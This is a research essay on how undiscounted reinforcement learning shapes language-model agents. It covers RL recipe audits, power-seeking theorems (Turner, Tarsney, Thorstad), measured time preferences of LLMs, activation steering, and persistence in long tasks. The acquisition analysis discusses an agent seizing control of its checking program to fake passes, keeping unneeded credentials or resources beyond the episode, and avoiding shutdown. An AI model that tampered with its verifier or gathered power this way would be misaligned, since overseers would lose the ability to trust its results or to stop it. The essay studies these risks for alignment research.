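Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report enough settings in *Explore More, Drift Less* for a nearly complete audit. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts per task at each of 90 training steps. An attempt earns 1 if its final state passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Check | What the paper gives | Effect on extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Limits in turns and tokens; about 258 response tokens per turn | None, but convert units |
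| Discount | No value; GRPO | None |
| Turn limit | 50 turns; running out scores 0 | Unknown |
| Token limit | 32,768 tokens; binds on 0.18% of attempts | At most about 0.002 on average |
| Length penalty | None listed | None |
| Reference model | Fixed base model; β = 0.0001; K3 in the loss | Nothing subtracted from the return |
| Divisor | All the agent's tokens in the batch | No bias from dividing by an attempt's own length |

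The missing discount doesn't matter, because basic GRPO has no γ. The recipe is therefore a version of configuration A with a shorter limit.

Attempts averaged 42.5 turns over the run, so twelve extra turns of setup would push an average attempt past the 50-turn limit and forfeit the whole reward. We can't tell from the average how many attempts reached turn 50, but Pu and colleagues mention that attempts got shorter during training. Early attempts must therefore have been even closer to the limit, and truncation was probably common among them. By the last training step, the average reward on the training tasks was 0.997, so no more than about 0.3 per cent of the scored attempts can have failed for any reason, including truncation.

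The shortening happened without a discount or a length penalty. Truncation may have caused it, or the agent may have needed fewer turns once it knew how to do the tasks. On the harder test set, raising the limits to 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens increased success from 54.6 to 66.1 per cent, which suggests that the 50-turn limit still cut off useful work. The sampling settings changed at the same time, so the higher limits may not account for all of the gain.

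Attempts that end in a server fault are left out of the group average. If each turn carries a fixed risk of a fault, scoring these attempts zero would have the same effect as a discount, and leaving them out avoids that effect. The software classifies each fault as caused by the server or the agent. If it wrongly attributes to the server a crash that the agent caused, the average omits a failure and the agent's approach looks better than it is.

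The KL penalty also stays out of the sum. verl, the library that Pu and colleagues used, doesn't apply KL in the reward when a developer turns on its KL loss. Even if the penalty were in the reward, with β = 0.0001 the KL divergence would have to reach 600 nats to cancel setup's gain of 0.06. Yet in a run without the penalty, success on the standard test set was 72.5 per cent instead of 79.5, and the model's outputs became far less varied. Averaging the loss within each attempt first, which gives tokens in long attempts less weight, lowered success to 74.1 per cent. Each version was run only once, but both results suggest that settings left out of the sum can affect what a policy learns.

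Pu and colleagues changed the scoring when they applied the same approach to software repair. A wrong patch scores 0, but an attempt that crashes, times out or produces no usable patch scores −0.2. If running out of turns counts as producing no patch, this penalty would lower the return in configuration A to 0.592 for the direct route and 0.591 for setup, which would erase setup's lead. Attempts also have a time limit of 5,400 seconds, so a slow tool call can lower the reward even if it uses few tokens.

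The paper leaves several things unknown:

- how many attempts reached the turn limit, and when in training they did so
- how long successful attempts were at each level of difficulty
- how many attempts dropped out because of server faults, which Pu and colleagues say they didn't log
- how far the trained policy departed from the base model over a whole attempt, in nats
- whether the agent's prompt stated the turn limit.

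A new behaviour that adds a few turns probably had an objective cost close to zero late in training. Calculating the cost early in training, when the policy's habits were forming, would require the truncation figures.

### Common mistakes

A training run with γ = 1 can still limit how long the model takes, though people often read γ = 1 as meaning that time doesn't matter. *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, sets γ to 1.0 but allows only 6 tool calls and 6,192 tokens of response. The direct route in the running example wouldn't fit within those limits, let alone the setup.

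The reward function can also include a time cost. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a training method called Toggle, which switches a token budget on and off at regular intervals. While the budget is on, a correct answer that exceeds it earns nothing, unless the model's average accuracy on that problem is below a threshold. The budget for each problem is set from the lengths of correct answers at the start of training and stays fixed. If early successes mostly took the direct route, a later success that includes setup might exceed the budget and earn nothing. Toggle shortened the outputs of an earlier Kimi model by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on performance. The description gives the accuracy threshold, the percentile that sets the budget and the switching interval only as symbols, so an outsider can't calculate the break-even gain.

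Confusing per-token and per-turn discounts causes very large errors. In configuration B, γ = 0.995 applies once per turn. If it were applied to each of setup's 6,000 extra tokens instead, setup would have to multiply the success rate by more than ten trillion to be worthwhile. The opposite mistake, applying a per-token discount once per turn, misses most of the reduction in reward.

Excluded attempts are also easy to overlook. If truncated attempts scored zero in configuration C, setup would return 0.607 − 0.03 = 0.577, less than the direct route's 0.594, so anyone who assumed that scoring would wrongly predict the direct route.

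Finally, a KL penalty measures how far the agent diverges from the reference model, not how long the episode lasts. In configuration C it subtracts 0.03 over 12 turns, or 0.0025 per turn, but 100 more turns would not necessarily subtract another 0.25. They would subtract nothing if the agent acted exactly as the reference model would.

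## Asking whether patience favours acquisition: the formal results

With γ = 1 and no turn limit, delay does not reduce an agent's return, so an optimal policy can spend extra turns on anything that raises the final reward. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that capable agents with quite different goals would tend to keep their options open, acquire resources and try to continue operating, because these help achieve many different goals.

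Patience matters to acquisition because the benefits of options and resources often come late. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, with the discount as one of the variables.

### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves forever among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each state it visits. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

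In the main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The other two lead to rooms with two states each. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and it can visit the other only by going back and forth between them.

Whenever a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right better. The reverse swap sometimes fails, because it can move the highest reward to the left-hand state where the agent can't stay. So among all the ways of rearranging the same rewards, at least as many favour right as left, which is what "most" means in the theorem. This holds at every γ, but it requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of the other, and few environments meet this condition.

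### How power depends on the discount

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

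If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. Each right-hand state has a power of 0.667, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.667 when γ is close to 0 to 0.583 at γ = 1. It falls because this state offers as much choice as a right-hand state on the next step, but in the long run the agent can spend at most half its time in the other left-hand state.

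A graph with two doors shows the effect of distance more clearly:

- near door → room → choice of 2 permanent ends
- far door → room → corridor → choice of 5 permanent ends

The near room has a power of 2/3 at every γ. The far room has a power of 1/2 + γ/3, because the agent has to pass through the corridor first.

| γ | Power of the near room | Power of the far room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
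| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

With a corridor of 100 states instead of one, the far room has more power only if γ is above about 0.993. At γ = 1 the length of the corridor makes no difference.

In this graph, patience also changes which door is best, favouring the one that leads to more options. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the reward in the next room, so each door is best for half the reward functions. If the agent considers only its long-run average reward, the far door is best for five-sevenths of them, because five of the seven ends are behind it.

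However, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In another graph from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. An agent can reach every long-run outcome from the more powerful state that it can from the other, and more, but for most goals going there is a detour.

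### Shutdown and the long-run average

The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. Shutdown is one of these states, but if the agent could end up in several others, most reward functions give at least one of them a higher reward than shutdown.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Avoiding ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score.

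They also conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They don't prove this, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems to decision procedures that someone can redirect by changing their parameters, a class he argues includes many useful training processes. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

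A language-model episode ends no matter what the agent does. If there is no reward afterwards, the average reward over unlimited time is zero for every policy, so the shutdown theorem gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

The comparison becomes possible if we treat each final state as giving its score as reward at every step forever. The long-run average reward then equals the chance of passing the check, as the undiscounted return does. But a submitted answer is now a permanent state, like shutdown, so the agent has no reason to avoid the end of the episode. It loses reward only if something stops it before it submits a passing answer.

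### A finite version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a setting closer to an episode. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it maximises expected utility over the possible outcomes. At each position, it has a set of available *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. The agent has more power at positions where this set is larger.

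To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome or rule out any utility function, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares four meanings of "larger":

| Relation | The more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | more often than the other |
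| Interiority | a set with the other's lotteries strictly inside it | almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least as often as the other |
| Permuted interiority | a set with a relabelled copy strictly inside it | more often than the other |

Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result. Suppose one option leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first option into one of these lotteries, so the second option has more power. But an agent chooses the second option only if it prefers B to A, which is just as likely as preferring A to B.

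In the running example, a discount makes success on turn 20 and success on turn 32 different outcomes, so an agent that spends 12 turns on setup gives up the earlier one. At γ = 1 they are the same outcome. If there is also no turn limit and setup breaks nothing, the agent can still do everything it could have done before, so by inclusion setup can't reduce its power. Under a 40-turn limit, the agent has only 28 turns left after setup. It may have gained some lotteries and lost others, in which case inclusion doesn't rank the positions before and after setup.

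Tarsney is partly answering the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his first two results are simple but informative. For example, whatever its goals, an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the interiority sense. Survival and free information also fit his definitions, since they normally leave an agent with at least the lotteries it would otherwise have had.

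He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3, so which option is more powerful depends on the agent's goal.

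The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which no expected-utility maximiser would rank below another position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents among many rivals of similar strength. Power does not always come at others' expense. If everyone in a group of friends would defer to whoever suggested a pizza topping, each of them has absolute power over the order.

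### Which acquisitions pay in an episode

A verifier removes the uncertainty about goals. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the value of a position is the highest chance of passing that the agent can achieve from it. The table applies this to the running example at γ = 1. Only the second row has a turn limit.

| Acquisition | Best chance of passing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool built in 12 setup turns | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.06 |
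| Removal of a 40-turn limit | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Control of the checking program | 0.60 → up to 1 | up to 0.40 |
| Credentials the task doesn't need | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 |
| Access that is useful only after the episode | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0 |

Acquisition can raise an agent's expected reward by no more than its current chance of failure. An agent that already passes 99 per cent of the time can gain at most 0.01, however much time or access it acquires. The possible gain is much larger on hard tasks, and a pass obtained by tampering with the check earns the same reward as an honest one.

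Acquisitions with zero gain have the same expected reward as not acquiring, so γ = 1 doesn't discourage them unless they increase the risk of failure or truncation. A discount would discourage them, but it would also require useful setup to meet the break-even ratio derived earlier. An attempt gets no credit for resources it leaves for a later attempt, because its update uses only its own reward.

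### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Arguments for catastrophic risk depend on the third claim, and he argues that existing ones don't establish it.

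The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would seek that much power. Thorstad grants that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that learned goals can generalise badly. But he finds that no existing example comes close to the necessary scale, and many involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task, and measurements of how trained agents behave are more relevant.

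He raises three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it establishes the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown bears on whether people could stop an agent that was already seeking dominance, but it doesn't show that the agent would seek dominance. An agent could also preserve its options to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat Dreamland like shutdown, in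 which case the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do.

Language-model outputs raise the same problem. With 50,000 possible tokens and a length limit, all but about one in 50,000 possible outputs run to the limit. If each output had its own random reward, the best one would almost always have the maximum length. With an accuracy check as the reward and γ = 1, an output's return doesn't depend on its length, so counting possible outputs would wrongly suggest that the objective favours long outputs.

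The third objection is that rearranging an agent's values is a poor guide to which values it is likely to have. Upbringing and learning, not just luck, explain why someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 rather than the reverse. The objection seems strong for a training run with a known verifier. Rearranging its rewards can mean rewarding the agent for code that fails the tests, which no developer would intentionally do.

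Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, in which Thorstad criticised the same theorems. Tarsney defends only the more modest claim that power is a convergent goal, and he accepts that the goals of real agents may be far from random. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't cite this reply. The two positions are largely compatible, since Thorstad mainly disputes the step from power being useful to agents pursuing it catastrophically.

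Another way to avoid the problem of random goals is to consider only goals that training could have produced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramár that an agent with any goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also cautions that results about optimal policies may not carry over to trained ones.

A verifier can rule out goals that make an agent fail during training, but it can't distinguish between goals that differ only after the episode ends. For example, an agent trying to "pass this check" and one trying to "keep passing checks for as long as possible" could behave identically in every training episode. The second agent would have a reason to keep resources past the end of an episode, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

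## Testing a trained model's stated preferences about delay

Training without a discount never rewards a model for preferring a later payoff to an earlier one. It can still teach the model to take extra turns when they raise the chance of success, which looks like patience within the task. If the same model waits for a larger sum of money, or advises a user to, that behaviour is a generalisation from its training and needs separate evidence.

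For a training discount to affect stated preferences about money, it would have to generalise from tokens or turns to days. "$50 today" and "$80 in 100 days" take about the same number of tokens to write, so even a heavy per-token discount would not directly favour either answer. Pre-training data also includes a lot of text about saving, interest and self-control, so a model would probably express some preferences about delay even before reinforcement learning.

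These tests measure a model's answers to hypothetical choices. The model receives no payment and doesn't have to wait, even if it chooses a one-year delay. Its behavior in a task, such as whether it persists through a long one, may be quite different from its answers.

### The smaller-sooner, larger-later test

Psychologists and economists measure time preference by offering people a smaller amount soon or a larger amount later. They vary the amounts or the delay to find the point at which a person switches. A common way to summarise the answers is the hyperbolic formula

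value = amount / (1 + k·delay)

where k is the discount rate, here per day. A higher k means less patience.

Suppose the choice is between $50 today and $80 in 100 days. Someone with k = 0.013 values the later payment at 80/2.3, or about $35, and takes the $50. Someone with k = 0.0025 values it at 80/1.25 = $64 and waits. Someone with k = 0.006 values the two options equally.

No single training discount γ can reproduce the effect of this k. Multiplying by γ once a day removes the same proportion of the remaining value every day, but the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.013 removes 1.3 per cent on the first day and only about 0.6 per cent on the 101st.

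### What the models chose

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller amount immediately. They analyzed only the models that preferred some money to none and valued the payment less as the delay grew. Only three models qualified, and all three discounted delayed payments more steeply than people had in earlier experiments. The nine models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

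Two years later, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 questions. When answering without a persona, Qwen3-4B had a discount rate k of 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model each had a k of 0.0016. The human controls had a k of 0.013, five to eight times as high. Three of the models probably share a value because 27 fixed questions can distinguish only a limited number of rates.

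The same team then searched for each model's switching point on each question by keeping the immediate sum fixed and raising the delayed one, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, and Qwen3-8B switched on only 8, with a median of 0.057. By this measure both models were less patient than the human controls, although the 8B median excludes the 19 questions on which it never switched.

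In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 5.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

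Converting all these results to the payment that would match $100 now after a one-year wait shows how far apart they are:

| Test | Measured rate | Equivalent of $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Kirby questionnaire, human controls | k = 0.013 | $575 |
| Kirby questionnaire, Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 | $191 |
| Kirby questionnaire, Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | k = 0.0016 | $158 |
| Switching-point search, Qwen3-4B | median k = 0.018 | $757 |
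| Switching-point search, Qwen3-8B | median k = 0.057 | about $2,200 |
| *EconEvals*, 16 models | 3.8–11.4% a year | $104–112 |

The Kirby questions use delays shorter than a year, so the first five rows are extrapolations. Even so, a model that looks very patient beside the human controls would require $158 or more, while the models in *EconEvals* would require about $110 or less. The *EconEvals* rates are close to ordinary interest rates, which suggests that those models were working out what a sensible saver would do with the money.

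Some models don't have an orderly preference to measure. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the premium for waiting, and fitted the probability of choosing the later payment as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d·delay + b_p·premium)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. An ordinary discounter has a negative b_d, because a longer delay makes the later payment less attractive, and a positive b_p. The fitted results for Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on, implied that it needed a smaller premium to accept a longer delay. That isn't patience in the sense of accepting delay for a better outcome, since the delay itself seems to make the option more attractive. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

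### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of offers. The one-year offers in *EconEvals* stop at $120, so a model that would wait a year only for $158 or more would have taken the immediate $100 every time. Most of the 16 models evidently didn't, because their choices fitted the estimated rates well. The switching-point search offers up to 20 times the immediate sum, so it can record very high rates that a narrower test would miss.

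Letting a model reason before it answers can also change its choice. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning, the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12. Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, arguing that immediate money is useful. When the delayed sum was $85, it had also mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days. In one case, the written reasoning evidently didn't determine the answer. Qwen3-4B gave almost the same argument for taking $47 at once whether the delayed sum was $924 or $925, but it chose to wait at $925.

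The model's choices also depend on whom it is choosing for. In human studies, heroin-dependent patients discounted about twice as steeply as controls. Telling the two Qwen models to answer as such a patient raised their k on the questionnaire by a factor of about 1.6. With written reasoning, however, the 8B model in this role mostly chose to wait. On one question it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, explaining this as practice in impulse control.

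Instructions about time also affect models' choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared choices under prompts that encouraged a focus on the future or on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under the future-oriented prompts. The paper also reports that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation were future-oriented when deciding as an AI. This result would be expected if training had made them patient, but also if they had learned from text that an AI is supposed to be far-sighted.

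Small changes in wording affect some models much more than others. Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 different user names added to the prompt. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in implied interest rates, and the names had no significant effect. However, adding a name is a mild change because it doesn't alter the question itself.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, using several wordings, what payment a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment, for users in each of 193 countries. Under two wordings, Mistral-Large-3 gave continental averages of roughly $9 to $18. Under a third, it gave $25, the highest value the test could record, for every country. The answers from DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2 varied much less across wordings. The payment measures the value of a user's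 waiting time rather than a discount rate. This is arguably closer to the burden a slow agent places on its user. However, a model that assigns a low dollar value to an hour hasn't shown that it would give up an early reward for a larger, later one.

A model can also choose the later option because it has misunderstood the question, and a tester could mistake this for patience unless the prompt sets a deadline that rules the later option out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the first option could meet. The main model in their study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, picked the ten-year option about half the time in these cases, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro,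 o3 and the Claude family chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

The results best support the modest claim that recent large models make fairly consistent choices about money on a user's behalf, at rates a bank might offer. No single k describes the small Qwen models' behaviour well enough to count as a trait.

### Changing the preference from inside the model

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed a model's choices without retraining it or rewording the question. They ran a short-term and a long-term answer to each of 400 questions through Qwen3-32B. One pair of answers contrasted what a team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. The researchers subtracted the average activations for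 the short-term answers from those for the long-term answers to get a direction in which the two kinds of answer differ.

They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answered new questions. In the main test, the model advised a user who could take one sum now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years. The delayed sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the *indifference multiplier*, the ratio of the delayed sum to the immediate one at which the model would be indifferent between them. The table gives the averages over 12 delays for the strongest intervention at layer 40 of 64.

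| Intervention | Indifference multiplier | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term answers | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards long-term answers | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest at long delays. With a ten-year wait, the model that was steered towards the short term always took the immediate sum, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. At the other extreme, a multiplier of 1.12 is close to 1, the value at which delay wouldn't matter.

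Any large enough disturbance might change a model's answers, so Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with disturbances of the same size in random directions. With the original direction, the multiplier was 4.55 to 14.46 times as high after steering towards the short term as after steering towards the long term, depending on the layer. With random directions, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so steering in opposite directions had no consistent effect. The original direction therefore carries information that the model uses in choices about delay.

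Mráz and Shenk may have steered a general style of answer that includes time preference, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, as they acknowledge. They tested one model with its reasoning switched off, and their strongest interventions were large compared with the model's activations. They didn't check whether telling the model to think about the long term would have had as much effect.

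Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar direction in their 4B model. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. They could best read from the activations whether an answer was short-term or long-term at layer 26, but steering there worked less well. Being able to read a preference from a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer controls it.

A single set of weights can produce very different stated preferences, since Qwen3-32B's training history was the same in all three rows of the table. A measured multiplier can't be attributed to a training discount without a comparison model that differs only in the discount. The direction could also have formed in pre-training.

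Steering may also affect more than stated preferences. On TravelPlanner, a test of writing travel itineraries, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term lowered it, as did very strong steering towards the long term. But writing an itinerary for several days doesn't require the model to wait, so this is evidence about planning more than patience.

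### Isolating the effect of the discount

None of these studies varies γ in training. The experiments by Ayoub, Chen, Ma and their colleagues described earlier did vary it, but they measured success and length, not choices between earlier and later payments. It is unclear whether anyone has varied γ in training and then measured those choices.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of existing models. Developers usually train reasoning models heavily on outcome rewards, so if that training made models patient, reasoning models should have lower implied interest rates. Fish and colleagues identify four of their models as reasoning models, with rates of 3.9, 4.9, 5.4 and 11.3 per cent, and four as non-reasoning, with rates of 4.1, 6.7, 7.4 and 11.4 per cent. The reasoning models' average is about one percentage point lower, and the ranges are almost the same. Even a clear gap would have been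 hard to interpret, because the models also differ in size, age, data and developer, and the discount factors used to train them are not public.

A controlled experiment would train copies of one base model on the same tasks, with the same token budget, at two discount factors. The tasks could follow the running example, where setup has an expected return 0.06 higher than the direct route at γ = 1. At γ = 0.97 per turn, the expected returns are 0.326 for the direct route and 0.249 for setup, so the direct route leads by 0.077. The two objectives would therefore favor different routes by roughly equal margins.

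Anything else that could penalize delay should be absent or identical in both runs. The turn limit should be high enough that attempts rarely reach it, and the loss should be divided by a constant instead of the response length. Basic GRPO does not use γ, so the researchers would have to multiply the final reward by 0.97 once per turn in the discounted runs. Attempts in those runs will probably become shorter, so training both models on the same total number of tokens would give the discounted model more attempts. Saving copies of both models after equal numbers of attempts would allow a second comparison.

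Before asking about money, the researchers should check that the two models choose different routes on new tasks of the same kind. If the models don't, identical stated preferences would not be evidence about generalisation either way.

The test itself should use choices that never appeared in training:

- money for the model itself, and money for a user
- outcomes other than money, such as a rough report today or a better one next week
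- delays from an hour to ten years, with later sums from 1 to 100 times the immediate one
- both orders of the options, and several wordings
- questions with a deadline that only one option can meet, to check understanding.

Each model should answer once without written reasoning and once with a fixed amount of it. Otherwise the discounted model might choose differently only because it had learned to reason less. The base model should take the same test first, since a difference between the trained models doesn't show which one's preferences changed. If undiscounted training produces patience, the γ = 1 model should accept smaller delayed sums than the base model. If only the discounted model changes, and it demands larger delayed sums, the discount teaches impatience and undiscounted training merely avoids teaching it.

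A third group of runs would help explain any difference. These would use γ = 1 on tasks where setup lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.54, so the model would learn to skip setup without any discount. If it became as impatient about money as the discounted model, the cause would be the habit of skipping setup, and γ would matter only because it can create that habit.

The researchers would need several training runs at each setting, because asking one model thousands of questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. With five runs per setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 0.63 times the standard deviation between runs, so a true difference smaller than that would be easy to miss.

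## Testing whether a trained agent persists in long tasks

A model's answers to questions about money are weak evidence of whether it will keep working on a long task, so a more direct test is to watch it work on one. Training on outcomes alone might teach an agent to prepare before it starts, to recover from mistakes or to keep going. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after such training to find out what had changed.

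### Better recovery without better single steps

Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of task in their main experiments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. BFCL requires sequences of function calls, and InterCode-SQL requires database queries. Further tests used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, and repeated the main comparisons with PPO and with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. The prompt always included the turn limit and the number of turns remaining.

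To compare single steps, they placed the 4B model in the same situations before and after GRPO training and sampled 16 actions from each version. The trained version scored higher in only 46.8 per cent of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8 per cent on FrozenLake. It tended to do worse early in an attempt and better later.

The trained version recovered from errors more often than the base model. Zhu and colleagues created errors by moving the FrozenLake agent away from its goal or by having a small model damage a DeepCoder-MT program. The trained version then chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks. When both versions continued from the same errors, the trained version succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on FrozenLake and the base model 38.6 per cent. On DeepCoder-MT, the rates were 38.5 and 22.9 per cent. On BFCL, the trained version corrected 41.4 per cent of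 191 faulty function calls in its next action, compared with 27.2 per cent for the base model.

The FrozenLake score may overstate the decline in single steps because it applies a discount factor of 0.95 per move. A step away from the goal and back takes two moves and lowers the score by about 10 per cent, even if the agent still arrives in time. GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't penalise that detour, so part of the decline may be because the agent is indifferent to speed, as expected under this objective.

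DeepCoder-MT scores each program by the tests it passes, with no discount. During training, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331 while the average score of single submissions fell by 0.097. The agent might submit a weak early program to learn from the test results, or it might be careless because there is no penalty if a later revision works. Either explanation fits the scores, and none of these tasks offers a separate setup stage that an agent could take or skip. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes agents rewarded only for success as exploitative, with every action directed at the task reward, and treats exploration as a separate process. That is a premise of its method, though, and an outcome reward can still favour exploration that makes success more likely.

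Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model better at combining ordinary actions into long attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the base model assigned the trained model's single actions almost as high a probability as its own, but it assigned a whole successful attempt a log-probability about 228 nats lower than the trained model did. I give this less weight than the error tests, because any changed policy assigns its own attempts a higher probability, on average, than the original policy does.

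### Moving to a tighter limit

The benefit of training depended on having enough turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4B model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Fixed" means GRPO training with the full turn limit, and "mixed" means training with varied limits.

| Task (full limit) | Base, quarter of limit | Fixed, quarter | Mixed, quarter | Base, full limit | Fixed, full | Mixed, full |
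|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

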